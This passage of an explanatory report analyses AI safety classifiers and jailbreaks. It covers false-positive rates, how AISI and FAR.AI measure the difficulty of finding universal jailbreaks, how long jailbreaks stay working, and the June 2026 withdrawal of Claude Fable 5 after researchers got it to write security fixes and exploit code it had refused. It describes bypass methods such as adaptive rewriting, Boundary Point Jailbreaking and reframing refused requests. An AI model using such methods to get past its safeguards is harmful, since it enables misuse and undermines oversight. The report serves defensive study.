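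Only about one blocked request in 5,000 is harmful, even though the classifier is right more than 99% of the time. Harmless requests outnumber harmful ones so heavily that even a small error rate produces far more wrong blocks than correct ones. If the provider reduced the share of harmless requests it blocks to 0.05%, it would still wrongly block 50,000 a day, and about one block in 500 would be harmful.

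A single block is therefore very weak evidence that a user means harm. The provider couldn't reasonably close 500,000 accounts a day, and it would struggle to have people read that many conversations. But it can switch that many users to a slightly weaker model, which helps explain why Anthropic chose a fallback.

The provider could also lower its threshold to catch the one request it missed. If that doubled the number of wrong blocks, the provider would wrongly block another 500,000 people a day to stop one request. That would be a bad trade for a scam email, but it might be a good one for a request for help with a pathogen. The right threshold depends on how much harm a single useful answer could do, and providers know much less about that than about their error rates.

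A safeguard that catches 99% of harmful requests may stop fewer than 99% of misusers, because someone who gets blocked can reword the request and try again. If every attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting through, a misuser would have an even chance of success after 69 attempts. Real attempts aren't independent, because most rewordings fail for the same reason as the original, and a method that works once will often work again.

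### What this means for dual-use work

Wrong blocks affect some users more than others. Suppose that 1% of the requests in the invented example are about security or biology, and that all the wrong blocks fall on them. The classifier would then block half of the requests in those fields, and most other users would never notice.

Something like this seems to have happened with Fable 5. Anthropic reported that fewer than 5% of sessions involved a fallback. The Hacker News (2026) points out that this figure includes correct blocks, so it is an upper limit on the share of sessions with a wrong block, not a false-positive rate. But it also averages over all users, including people who only want help with an essay. A security practitioner quoted by SecurityBrief mistook the 5% for a false-positive rate and said that legitimate security prompts had triggered the safeguards far more often in testing.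 The usual identifiers for publicly known flaws were often enough to cause a switch to Opus 4.8.

The restrictions affected biologists more, because Fable 5 launched with almost all biology questions blocked. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains why dangerous requests are hard to separate from legitimate research. Making a live vaccine means growing the pathogen it protects against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on toxic parts of snake venom. Anthropic says that people who want to do harm know how to disguise dangerous work as this kind of research. It also judged that Fable 5 could give such people help they couldn't find elsewhere. Waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the whole model by weeks or months, so Anthropic launched it with a crude one.

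Two months later, on August 7, Anthropic replaced the classifier with a version retrained on new examples. The company had rewritten the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in detail and asked experts to comment on the changes. In its tests, biology fallbacks fell by about 85%. Users could now ask Fable 5 to interpret lab results or explain symptoms, and doctors could get more help with clinical work. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, by then Claude Opus 5.

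A provider can reduce wrong blocks by raising the threshold, but it will then miss more harmful requests. Retraining can reduce both errors, because the classifier gets better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Anthropic describes the August change as an improvement of this kind, and says it checked that the new classifier still generally catches harmful and dual-use research. Anthropic gives no miss rate to go with the 85% figure, so outsiders can't tell whether the change made misuse easier.

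The cyber safeguards also became more precise. Fable 5.1, released in September 2026, lets all users look for flaws in source code. It still blocks searches for flaws in compiled programs, because companies usually ship software in that form and attackers often have nothing else to work from. Anthropic kept a wide safety margin because the new model was better at hacking, but reports that it wrongly blocks fewer requests than Fable 5 did at launch.

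Wide margins also hinder security work, because a classifier that can't distinguish defenders from attackers denies both the best model's help. Anthropic addresses this by checking the user as well as the request. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable 5.2 still has strong cyber and biology safeguards, but organisations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply to use Mythos 5.2 instead.

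## How hard it is to find a working jailbreak

Testers have several ways to measure how hard it is to get past a model's safeguards, and a model that looks very secure on one measure can look weak on another.

### What testers measure

The simplest measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that get a useful answer with a particular jailbreak. It depends heavily on which requests the testers chose and what they count as useful. For example, a model that explains why a pathogen is dangerous has given an answer, but not one that helps anybody grow it.

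Testers also look at how many requests a jailbreak covers. A narrow jailbreak unlocks one behaviour, so the attacker has to start again for the next question. A universal jailbreak is a method that works on most harmful requests in a domain, such as chemical weapons or hacking. An attacker with a serious project needs answers to many questions, so most testers concentrate on universal jailbreaks.

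Other measures count the attacker's time or money. Expert hours include the time a skilled person needs to think up new approaches, but they depend on who the expert is and how much the provider has told them. Dollar figures are easier to compare across models, but they often include only the provider's charges for requests, not the attacker's labour or the accounts they lose.

### Expert hours

By December 2025, AISI had found universal jailbreaks for every system it had tested. The answers it extracted were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards.

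Some jailbreaks had become much harder to find. AISI compared two unnamed leading models released six months apart. An expert looked for a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in each. This took 10 minutes on the older model, because a publicly known weakness still worked. It took more than seven hours on the newer one, about 40 times as long, and the expert had to develop a new method. The newer safeguards made the search longer, but the two jailbreaks performed about equally well.

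What seven hours would mean for a real attacker is hard to infer. Davies, in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about this work at AISI, calls expert time "a pretty rough metric". AISI expects a novice would need far longer. Its experts have also had help that no ordinary user gets. When they tested OpenAI's biosecurity safeguards, the company gave them unreleased prototypes, its internal policy guidance, versions of the model with some guardrails removed, and the written reasoning of its monitoring models. It also switched off some safeguards and account enforcement during the tests. On the other hand, a determined group could keep trying for months.

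The improvement was also very uneven. Davies describes one model that took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse but only about 10 minutes for other kinds of harm. Among the latest models from different companies, some took about 30 minutes and others about five hours. Companies had built extra defences for a small set of requests, so a screenshot of a new model writing something vile on the day of its release is very weak evidence of how well the model's safeguards protect information on pathogens.

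AISI suggests that a category is easier to defend if it has few harmless uses, because the provider can block more requests without annoying ordinary customers. That would help explain why biology has had the strongest protection. But AISI found gaps even within a single category, where some models answered certain malicious requests without a jailbreak.

AISI got past the safeguards on open-weight models, which anyone can remove, about as quickly as those on the less well-defended closed models. On this measure, a closed model with poor safeguards offers little more protection than an open one.

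A model's resistance to attack is only weakly related to its capability. AISI and the security company Gray Swan ran a public competition in which people attacked many different models, and AISI compared each model's resistance with its score on a hard science test. Resistance rose slightly with the score, which accounted for only about a tenth of the variation (R² = 0.097). A smarter model can be easier to attack if it understands a disguised request that a weaker monitor doesn't. AISI concludes that the strength of safeguards depends mostly on how much effort the company puts into them.

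### FAR.AI's leaderboard

FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, measured the difficulty in dollars and used the same attacks on every model. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) first broke known jailbreaks down into 67 building blocks: 23 ways of presenting a harmful request, 21 additions that make a refusal less likely, 17 ways of changing the form of the text and 6 follow-up messages. They took most of the ideas from published papers, code repositories and online forums, but wrote their own versions because providers tend to block the exact prompts that circulate widely.

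The blocks fit together in more than 100 million ways. FAR.AI tried 1,000 random combinations and 500 built by one experienced red-teamer. The test set had 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half asked for specific technical information that has little legitimate use, and the other half were more general but plainly harmful.

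Trying every combination on every request would have taken 540,000 prompts per model, so the researchers filtered the combinations in stages. They tried each one on eight requests per domain and kept it for that domain if it worked on at least four. They tried those they kept on 24 more requests, and again kept those that worked on at least half. They then tried the remaining combinations on all 72 requests in the domain. FAR.AI called a combination a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on at least 54 of the 72 (75%). An automatic grader counted an answer as a success only if it complied, addressed the request and contained enough of the harmful details that the researchers had listed in advance.

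The table gives the results for July 2026.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks in 500 expert-guided combinations | Average cost of each one found at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found (estimated floor of $14,200) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found (estimated floor of $14,200) |

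Expertise made a large difference on the weaker models. About 6% of the random combinations were universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, compared with 77% of the expert's. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 2% and 46%. Both sets of combinations exposed the same weaknesses and nearly always did best in the same domains. The expert's advantage was mostly knowing which few building blocks work, and someone could give a novice that knowledge in a short list.

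The results support AISI's view that effort matters more than capability. The test also found no universal jailbreaks for Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5, the older models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Random search found more universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 than for its predecessor, Grok 4.3. Grok 4.5 did improve on biology, where the expert's combinations produced ten universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.3 and none for Grok 4.5.

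Random search found no universal jailbreak for biology in any of the four models in the table. FAR.AI also sent the harmful requests without any jailbreak, and the results suggest why. Google's systems blocked at least 97% of the biology requests before Gemini 3.1 Pro produced an answer, but less than 3% in every other domain. Google seems to have put a strong filter around biology and relied mostly on the model's own refusals in other domains.

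The biology result is weaker evidence than it looks because the automatic grader missed many successful jailbreak attempts. FAR.AI checked the grader against 600 answers labeled by people. The grader wrongly counted only 2% of failed attempts as successes, but missed 24% of real successes overall and 33% in biology. If it missed a third of the successes for every combination, a jailbreak that worked on every biology request would score only 67%, below the 75% threshold. The misses are probably not spread that evenly, but the true number of universal jailbreaks is likely to be higher than the table shows.

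FAR.AI also uses these attacks to define a "Minimal Standard for Safeguards". A model meets it if nobody can use known or cheap means to find a combination of the listed techniques that reliably gets dangerous help in the five domains. The standard is deliberately low. Timm and colleagues say a model can pass without being secure, but a failure shows that its developer has left out defences that competitors already use and have publicly described. They think the strongest models did well because their developers had spent more than a year improving several layers of defence. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement, suggests that governments could require the standard for the AI systems they buy.

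### How FAR.AI estimated the costs

The $58 and $278 figures are averages that FAR.AI calculated by dividing what it spent on random combinations by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. The whole search cost roughly $3,650 for Grok 4.5 and $5,000 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each of these jailbreaks is universal in at least one domain, but the full results do not support the announcement's suggestion that $58 buys one that works in all five.

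An attacker doesn't need 63 jailbreaks, so Timm and colleagues also estimated the cost of finding the first one:

expected cost = price per attempt × attempts per combination × combinations tried before one works

They assume an attacker who limits the number of attempts by trying each combination on eight requests and dropping it if fewer than four work. The attacker then tests the remaining combinations on up to 95 more requests, for a total of 103, which is enough to be fairly sure that a combination clears the 75% threshold. If one combination in ten passed the first check, the attacker would need an average of 8 + 0.1 × 95 = 17.5 attempts per combination instead of 103.

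The researchers then raise the estimate if the working combinations closely resemble each other. Ten variations on one trick amount to one weakness, which an attacker searching at random is less likely to find than one of ten separate weaknesses. With this correction, finding a first universal jailbreak for hacking costs about $206 on Grok 4.5 and $581 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Without the quick check, it would cost $954 on Grok and $6,200 on Gemini.

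The formula fails when a search finds no working combination, because the estimated number of combinations to try becomes infinite. FAR.AI therefore uses a statistical shortcut called the rule of three. Suppose a share *p* of all combinations would work. The chance that 1,000 random ones all fail is (1 − *p*)^1,000, which drops to 5% when *p* is about 0.3%. After 1,000 failures, we can therefore be 95% confident that at most about three combinations in 1,000 work, or one in 333. FAR.AI put a limit of this kind into its cost formula and got about $14,200.

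FAR.AI reports the same $14,200 floor for every model and domain where it found no working jailbreak, including Grok 4.5 on biology. The figure reflects how far the researchers searched, so it doesn't indicate whether Fable 5 is slightly or vastly harder to break than the floor implies. It is also a floor on the average cost, so a lucky attacker could pay much less. If one combination in 333 worked, an attacker would have about a 63% chance of finding one within the first 333 tries.

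The estimate assumes the attacker already has FAR.AI's tools, and it counts only the provider's charges for the requests. Someone without the tools would have to build them, and someone whose account got closed would have to open another. But an expert could do much better than random search. At an assumed rate of $200 an hour, the seven hours AISI's expert needed in 2025 would cost $1,400, a tenth of FAR.AI's floor. The two figures come from different models and very different levels of access, but they show that a jailbreak can be expensive to find by random search and still be much cheaper for a specialist to find.

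### Attacks that adapt to the target

FAR.AI wrote all its attacks in advance and left out methods that use the model's response to each attempt to improve the next one. Timm and colleagues explain that such methods can be especially effective against the best-defended models, where fixed attacks stop making progress, but that running them on so many requests would have cost too much. This is the most important gap in the test, because a skilled attacker would learn from each failure.

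Claude Opus 4.8 shows that a failed search for universal jailbreaks can be a poor guide to how often an attacker will succeed at specific tasks. None of FAR.AI's 1,500 combinations was a universal jailbreak for the model. But when Anthropic had an automated attacker attempt hacking tasks with it, the attacker succeeded 56.6% of the time, according to SC Media. The attacker could take up to 400 turns and go back a step whenever a safeguard blocked it. Many of the tasks were simple, such as encrypting files on a remote server, and success on them is not the same as a universal jailbreak.

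The same automated attacker succeeded only 5.4% of the time against Fable 5, and Anthropic had seen no success on more complex and realistic tasks. In Anthropic's public bug bounty, participants made about 100,000 attempts to break the model over an estimated 1,000 hours and found two narrow jailbreaks but no universal one. The total time is over a hundred times AISI's seven hours, but members of the public are not specialists with inside information, so the ratio doesn't measure how much harder Fable 5 is to break.

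For GPT-5.6 Sol, the results appear to conflict. FAR.AI found nothing, whereas AISI found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of its tests, often within hours. OpenAI reports this in the model's system card, the safety document it published in July 2026. Some of the jailbreaks let the model carry out long tasks, such as finding software flaws and writing attacks that exploit them, and they seemed to leave its abilities intact. OpenAI worked to block each jailbreak before launch, but AISI expected to find similar ones.

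Both results can be right, because the tests differed. AISI's experts adapted their attacks to this model. They could see the exact policy wording and the monitor's reasoning, and were told immediately what the classifiers had flagged. A criminal would have none of that information. FAR.AI also tested the model in mid-July, and OpenAI had been fixing weaknesses since early June. The findings suggest that GPT-5.6 Sol is well protected against people who try known tricks but not against experts who know how its defences work. They are much weaker evidence about skilled criminals without inside information, the group defenders would most like to know about.

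OpenAI also searched for universal jailbreaks, using the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on A100 AI chips. At an assumed $1 an hour, that is $700,000 of computing, about 50 times FAR.AI's floor. The company tested the best jailbreak it found on CyberGym, a set of multi-step hacking tasks. With the blocking safeguards off, the model solved 83.0% of the tasks using the jailbreak and 83.6% without it, so the jailbreak hardly made it less capable. With the safeguards on, the jailbreak succeeded on 10% of the tasks, and on none after further repairs.

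In February 2026, UK AISI showed that an automated method can generate universal jailbreaks even against the best-defended systems, so a large budget is not the only way to search for them.

Companies have since strengthened their models as well as the classifiers around them. On OpenAI's own tests of cyber jailbreaks, GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The lower figure suggests that GPT-5.6 Sol relied heavily on its other safeguards to stop attacks that got past its training. But a company's score on its own jailbreak tests can't show how well a model will resist new jailbreaks, and AISI's experts already had to invent a new one in 2025.

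Even a successful jailbreak may not produce correct instructions. FAR.AI checked whether answers were specific and relevant, but not whether they would work. Earlier research found that jailbreaks often make a model's answers worse. Timm and colleagues cite newer work suggesting that this effect disappears as models improve, and the CyberGym result suggests the same. AISI also cautions that a model's compliance may not reflect the real risk, because an answer can be wrong or too difficult for a novice to use.

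### Why repeated tries matter

An attacker who keeps trying will probably find a working jailbreak even if each try has only a 1% chance of success, provided the tries are independent. The chance of at least one success is about 63% after 100 tries (1 − 0.99^100) and 95% after 300. At a few cents a try, this is cheap unless the provider notices and closes the account.

Whether repeating a request works depends on how the safeguards fail. Timm and colleagues sent each of their 360 harmful requests ten times with no jailbreak. If every try had an independent 1% chance of success, about 34 of the requests should have got through at least once. Grok 4.5 answered 15, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered one each, and Fable 5 answered none. Repeating the same request is evidently a poor method against most of these models. An attacker gains more from varying the attempt, which makes it less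 likely that every try fails for the same reason.

Long tasks are also harder to complete with a jailbreak, because the safeguards can block any step. OpenAI says serious hacking with a model takes dozens to hundreds of steps, so it worries more about universal jailbreaks than narrow ones. If a jailbreak gets each step past the safeguards 99% of the time, and one block ends the job, the attacker completes a 100-step task 37% of the time. At 95% per step, the chance falls to about 0.6%.

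OpenAI similarly assumes that a would-be biological attacker would need repeated help as problems come up, so it is less concerned about a single answer that gets past one layer of defence. This is plausible for a novice who has to learn laboratory work, but less so for an expert who is missing one detail. A block also ends a long task only if the attacker can't go back and rephrase the last step, and Anthropic allowed its automated attacker to go back and rephrase.

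## How long a jailbreak keeps working

Seven hours of an expert's time is easier to justify for a jailbreak that works for a year than for one that works for an afternoon. How long a jailbreak lasts depends partly on who knows about it, because a provider can only fix a weakness it has noticed or heard about.

### From discovery to patch

A publicly posted jailbreak tends to stop working soon, but until then anyone can use it. In May 2024, a jailbreaker known as Pliny the Prompter, or Pliny the Liberator, posted one for GPT-4o within hours of the model's launch. According to VentureBeat's *An interview with the most prolific jailbreaker of ChatGPT*, people could paste it into ChatGPT until OpenAI patched it. Because pasting it took no skill, even a few days of public use can matter more than months of use by one expert.

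Someone who finds a jailbreak can also keep it private or sell it. Antipov (2026) reports in *Кому Claude, а кому — соучастник* that one hacker turned a jailbreak for Claude into a paid service for carrying out attacks. By late July, other cybercriminals had begun to test and spread the method. Secrecy should make a jailbreak last longer, although each paying customer adds requests that the provider might notice.

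A jailbreak can keep working after it is reported to the provider. Companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they learn of it, but they set their own timelines and don't guarantee that they will act, write Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that it produced step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. Google, Meta and xAI (now SpaceXAI) exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. Google says such problems take long-term work to fix. Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree, because some methods let a defender block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples.

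OpenAI and Anthropic pay for reports of jailbreaks that unlock help with biological and similar weapons, but participants must sign agreements not to discuss what they find. It is unclear whether they may warn another company whose model has the same weakness, so a jailbreak could stop working on one model but keep working on another. Anthropic's newer programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 requires no such agreement and explicitly allows researchers to tell other companies.

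Even a company with reporting channels may leave a weakness unfixed. In December 2026, iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026) reported a researcher's claim that a Claude jailbreak described in July still worked and that Anthropic was not answering emails about it. The claim is one side of a dispute, but if it is true, the jailbreak had kept working for about five months after its discoverer described it.

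Anthropic has also moved much faster than that. By July 1, less than three weeks after withdrawing Fable 5, it was reportedly running a new classifier against the technique that led to the withdrawal (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*). Anthropic had an unusually strong reason to hurry, so three weeks is probably a poor guide to how long it takes to address an ordinary report.

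### What a patch leaves working

Blocking an exact prompt doesn't necessarily block the idea behind it, as Timm and colleagues showed with their rewritten versions of published techniques.

*From safety research prompt to cross model universal*, a post on the forum LessWrong, shows that the effect of a partial fix can vary widely with the model and the part of the jailbreak it blocks. Its author built a universal jailbreak from six components, each similar to something already in the literature, and then removed them one at a time. Removing the most important one cut the success rate by 98 percentage points on Claude 3.7 Sonnet but by only 49 points on Gemini 2.5 Pro, where the jailbreak still worked 47% of the time. Removing another made no difference on any model, so training a model to recognise only that component would not have made the jailbreak less effective.

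Attackers can also automate the variation. In *A Red Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), Franco, who heads a security lab at the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence (AI4I), ran four families of jailbreak against Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 on 7,826 harmful requests, and had three other models check each apparent success. Fixed ways of disguising a request hardly worked any more. Adaptive search, in which an attacking model rewrites its prompt after each failure, was the main method that still worked. The strongest search succeeded on 11.5% of requests to Opus 4.8 and 6.1% to Fable 5, usually within one or two rewrites. If a prompt found this way stops working, the attacker can use the same program to search for another.

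Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated method that UK AISI described in February 2026, raises the same problem for patching. It searches for pieces of text that stop a classifier from flagging the request that follows. When Anthropic's researchers tested it on the company's classifiers, a single run produced 135 such texts. Blocking one would leave the other 134, so a lasting fix has to detect what the texts have in common or detect the search while it is running.

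### Old jailbreaks on new models

A new model gives its developer a chance to fix many old weaknesses at once. 0DIN, a company that pays researchers for jailbreaks, tries its whole catalogue on each new model. *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* (Hall, 2026) reports that 130 of 0DIN's known jailbreaks worked on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5. The Fable 5 figure is a minimum, because Anthropic withdrew the model before 0DIN finished testing. If none of the 91 were new, 70% of the jailbreaks that worked on Opus 4.7 still worked on Opus 4.8, and an attacker with a private collection that size would still have had many that worked.

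*JailMeter* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reran 11 published jailbreak methods on 12 Llama and GPT models and likewise found that success generally fell on newer models, most clearly within a model family. Some methods also did much worse than their inventors had reported, apart from any effect of patches. *JailMeter* counted an answer as a success only if it fully answered the original question. Only about 22% of 330 GPT-4o mini answers that contained no obvious refusal met that standard. Part of the apparent decline of old jailbreaks may therefore come from stricter grading of attacks that never worked very well.

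The LessWrong post follows one jailbreak for longer than most studies do. The author found the jailbreak in September 2025 and later tested it on 23 models from seven providers, using 179 requests about weapons and hacking. Some of the results are below.

| Model | Success without reasoning | Success with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100% | Not tested |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% | 0% |
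| Kimi K2.5 | 99.4% | 23.5% |
| Kimi K3 | About 20% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (29 hacking requests only) | 90% | 66% |

The same prompt no longer worked on Anthropic's newer models but still worked on Google's. Grok 4 had been among the easiest models to break with it in autumn 2025, but Grok models resisted it much better in later tests. The author suspects that xAI may have fixed this particular jailbreak but couldn't confirm it. Kimi K3's results suggest that a jailbreak can also stop working because the model recognizes it. When Kimi K3 had time to reason, it explicitly identified the prompt as a jailbreak attempt in at least 86% of cases.

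A jailbreak can also stop working by accident. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) reports that only 4.7% of 3,212 prompts tested on twelve models worked at least nine times in ten on every model. Jailbreaks carried over more often between models with the same base model, the raw model that a developer then trains to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. A company that builds its next release on the same base should therefore expect more of the old jailbreaks to keep working than if it started from a new one.

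Fewer studies retest a jailbreak after reporting it to the developer. In *For Research Purpose Only* (2026), researchers tested attacks in May 2026 and tried them again on the newer GPT-5.6 Sol after telling developers about their own method. The older attacks they used for comparison either failed or were stopped by OpenAI's filters before reaching the model. Their own method was much weaker than before but still worked some of the time.

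### The jailbreak that DeepSeek didn't fix

A jailbreak shared on social media for DeepSeek-V3.2 also worked, unchanged, on its successor, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026), published by FAR.AI on May 11, 2026, reports that V4-Pro refused every harmful request that the testers made plainly. With the jailbreak, which took about 15 minutes to use, it complied with 100% of the requests. Two other attacks, which took 45 and 150 minutes, worked 99.6% of the time. The jailbroken model kept nearly all its ability in biology, chemistry and coding.

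Struppek and colleagues point out that nobody can patch copies of an open-weight model once people have downloaded them. But the testers used DeepSeek's official API, where the company could have added a filter at any time. It could also have trained the new model to resist a jailbreak that was already public. The result therefore reflects how much effort DeepSeek made more than it reflects the model's open weights. A closed model from an equally careless company could have kept the same weakness just as long.

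### Pliny's claim of a method that is hard to patch

In July 2026 Pliny claimed to have a universal jailbreak method that companies would find hard to patch. This is plausible because general techniques outlast exact prompts. But testers would need to try the method on many requests to establish that it is universal. They would also need to repeat the tests over months, on models whose developers have seen the method and tried to block it, to establish that it is hard to patch.

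An earlier dispute shows why screenshots aren't enough. In June Pliny posted screenshots and said that a method using several AI agents had got useful information out of Fable 5 on subjects including hacking, chemistry and explosives. Anthropic told SecurityWeek that the post did not demonstrate a jailbreak of the model's safety systems, because a real one would have to get past the core safeguards and give meaningful help. Anthropic has an obvious interest in that definition, but independent testers use a similar one. Pliny has produced working jailbreaks before, including the one for GPT-4o, so the July claim is worth testing properly. Until it passes such a test, it is weak evidence that an unpatchable method exists. The retest on GPT-5.6 Sol, though of a different method, suggests that a technique is more likely to lose much of its power but keep some.

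### How much a jailbreak degrades the answers

Patches can make a jailbreak less useful even when they don't stop it. An attacker who can no longer use a simple trick has to use a more elaborate one, and the model may answer worse because it has to deal with the trick as well as the question. Nikolić and colleagues named this loss in *The Jailbreak Tax* (2025). To measure it, they took questions with checkable answers, in subjects such as biology and mathematics, and made a model refuse them. They then jailbroke the model and compared its accuracy with what it had been before:

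jailbreak tax = (original accuracy − jailbroken accuracy) ÷ original accuracy

If a model normally gets 80% of questions right but only 60% when jailbroken, the tax is 25%. The formula counts only questions on which the jailbreak worked, so refusals don't affect it.

Jailbroken models have lost less accuracy as models have improved. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on five sets of mostly biological questions. The study tried ten ways of asking for each answer and kept the best result, as a careful attacker would. The small model Claude Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its accuracy, while Claude Opus 4.6, with no limit on its reasoning, lost 7.7%. Many of the jailbreaks disguise the request in a code, and the stronger models could read codes that Haiku could not.

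Jailbreaks reduced Opus 4.6's performance only slightly on questions that mostly needed recall, but more on those that needed several steps of reasoning. In a preliminary test on a long autonomous task, a version of Opus 4.6 without refusals lost 40% of its performance on average under a subset of the jailbreaks. OpenAI measured the near-zero loss on GPT-5.6 Sol with its single best jailbreak, but a serious attacker would also use the best one available.

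Zhu and colleagues also tested which jailbreaks could still get 25 harmful biology requests past Anthropic's latest classifier. Most rarely succeeded, even though many came from expert testers or people in Anthropic's bug bounty. Some elaborate codes got through 52% to 92% of the time but reduced the model's ability by about a third. Boundary Point Jailbreaking got through 92% to 100% of the time and reduced the model's ability by less than 5%. The researchers advise developers who argue that a frontier model is safe to release not to count on jailbreaks making it less capable.

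### The chance that one is working today

Two numbers determine how often a model has a working jailbreak: how frequently people find new ones and how long each lasts. If new jailbreaks arrive at a rate of λ per day and last D days on average, then λD of them are working at a typical moment. If they also arrive independently of each other, the chance that none is working is e^(−λD), so:

chance that at least one works = 1 − e^(−λD)

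The inputs here are invented. If a new jailbreak appears every 60 days and each lasts 14 days, λD is 14/60 and the chance is about 21%. If one appears every week, λD is 2 and the chance is about 86%.

Faster patching helps much more when jailbreaks are rare. Halving a jailbreak's life to seven days cuts the chance that one is working from 21% to 11% when they are rare, but only from 86% to 63% when a new one appears every week. To get the weekly case down to 5%, the provider would have to patch each jailbreak within about nine hours on average, so it would probably do better to make jailbreaks harder to find.

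A few long-lived jailbreaks can matter more than many short-lived ones. If nine in ten last three days and the tenth lasts 180, the average is almost 21 days. If new ones arrive at random, once every 60 days on average, the chance that at least one works at any given time is 29%. The long-lived ones are probably those that nobody has published, so an average based on public cases is likely too low.

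Independence is the weakest assumption. One discovery often leads to several variations, and one retrained classifier may block them all. If the weekly jailbreaks came in groups of five that appeared and stopped working at the same time, there would be a new group every five weeks and the chance would fall from 86% to 33%. Nobody outside the companies can put good numbers into the formula. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent body to collect reports and publish, for each model, how often people find jailbreaks and how long the developer takes to fix them. That would give a rough estimate of λ and of the part of D that follows a report to the company.

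The formula also gives the chance that *someone* has a working jailbreak, which can be far higher than the chance that a typical misuser has one. Suppose people find one jailbreak a week, but only one in 20 reaches a particular amateur, and it works for four more days after reaching them. The amateur gets one every 140 days on average and has about a 3% chance of having a working one on a given day, while the chance that someone has one is 86%.

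At the same rate, an amateur who can wait a year has about a 93% chance of getting at least one jailbreak. The average wait is 140 days, about as long as open-weight models take to catch up with closed ones at hacking. Four days of access may be plenty for someone who needs a few answers and has the questions ready, but someone who needs months of help with laboratory work would have to find a new jailbreak each time the last one stopped working.

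## The recall of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

A provider that learns of a jailbreak can also withdraw the whole model. Anthropic did this with Claude Fable 5 on June 12, 2026, three days after launch, because the US government had restricted who could use it. The government acted after researchers at Amazon got Fable 5 to do security work that Anthropic had meant to block. There is still dispute over how dangerous that was.

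### From launch to withdrawal

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on Tuesday, June 9, and gave Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of security partners. In the month before, Anthropic had doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on safeguards. According to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, its own staff, government testers and outside firms spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak. Testers did find weaknesses, however. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the think tank CNAS, notes that UK AISI had a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to long autonomous tasks within days. Both accounts can be true if that jailbreak worked on too few kinds of request to count as universal.

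Pliny the Liberator made the first public claim of a jailbreak soon after the launch. Anthropic replied, in SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, that some of the posted answers hadn't come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information from public sources. The security expert Bruce Schneier wrote in *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026) that the restriction on cyberattacks "was bypassed within days", but he did not discuss what the bypass had produced.

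Amazon's researchers used a much simpler method. They asked Fable 5 to review open-source code with known flaws, and new code with flaws they had planted, for security problems. When the model refused, they asked it to fix the code, and it did. They then turned its output into scripts that tested the fixes, which took several more steps by hand. Katie Moussouris, who read the researchers' paper, gives this account in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. Anthropic adds that in one case Fable 5 wrote code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw. Even an ordinary fix can help an attacker, because comparing the repaired code with the original shows where the weakness was.

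Amazon, which is one of Anthropic's largest investors and sells its models, promptly told Anthropic about the finding, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026). On June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding during a call with White House officials about something else. They suggested that he tell the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did so that day, adding that he worried about the hacking abilities of every company's frontier models. At least five other companies called officials about Fable 5, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). It is unclear whether Amazon ran the tests on its own initiative. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Politico source who said the government had asked for Amazon's feedback. Amazon would say only that governments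 often "seek our counsel on potential security risks" and that it keeps such discussions private.

The administration and Anthropic describe Friday, June 12 differently. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic said the company got a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take down both models because of a "national security threat", with no details. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, wrote that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused.

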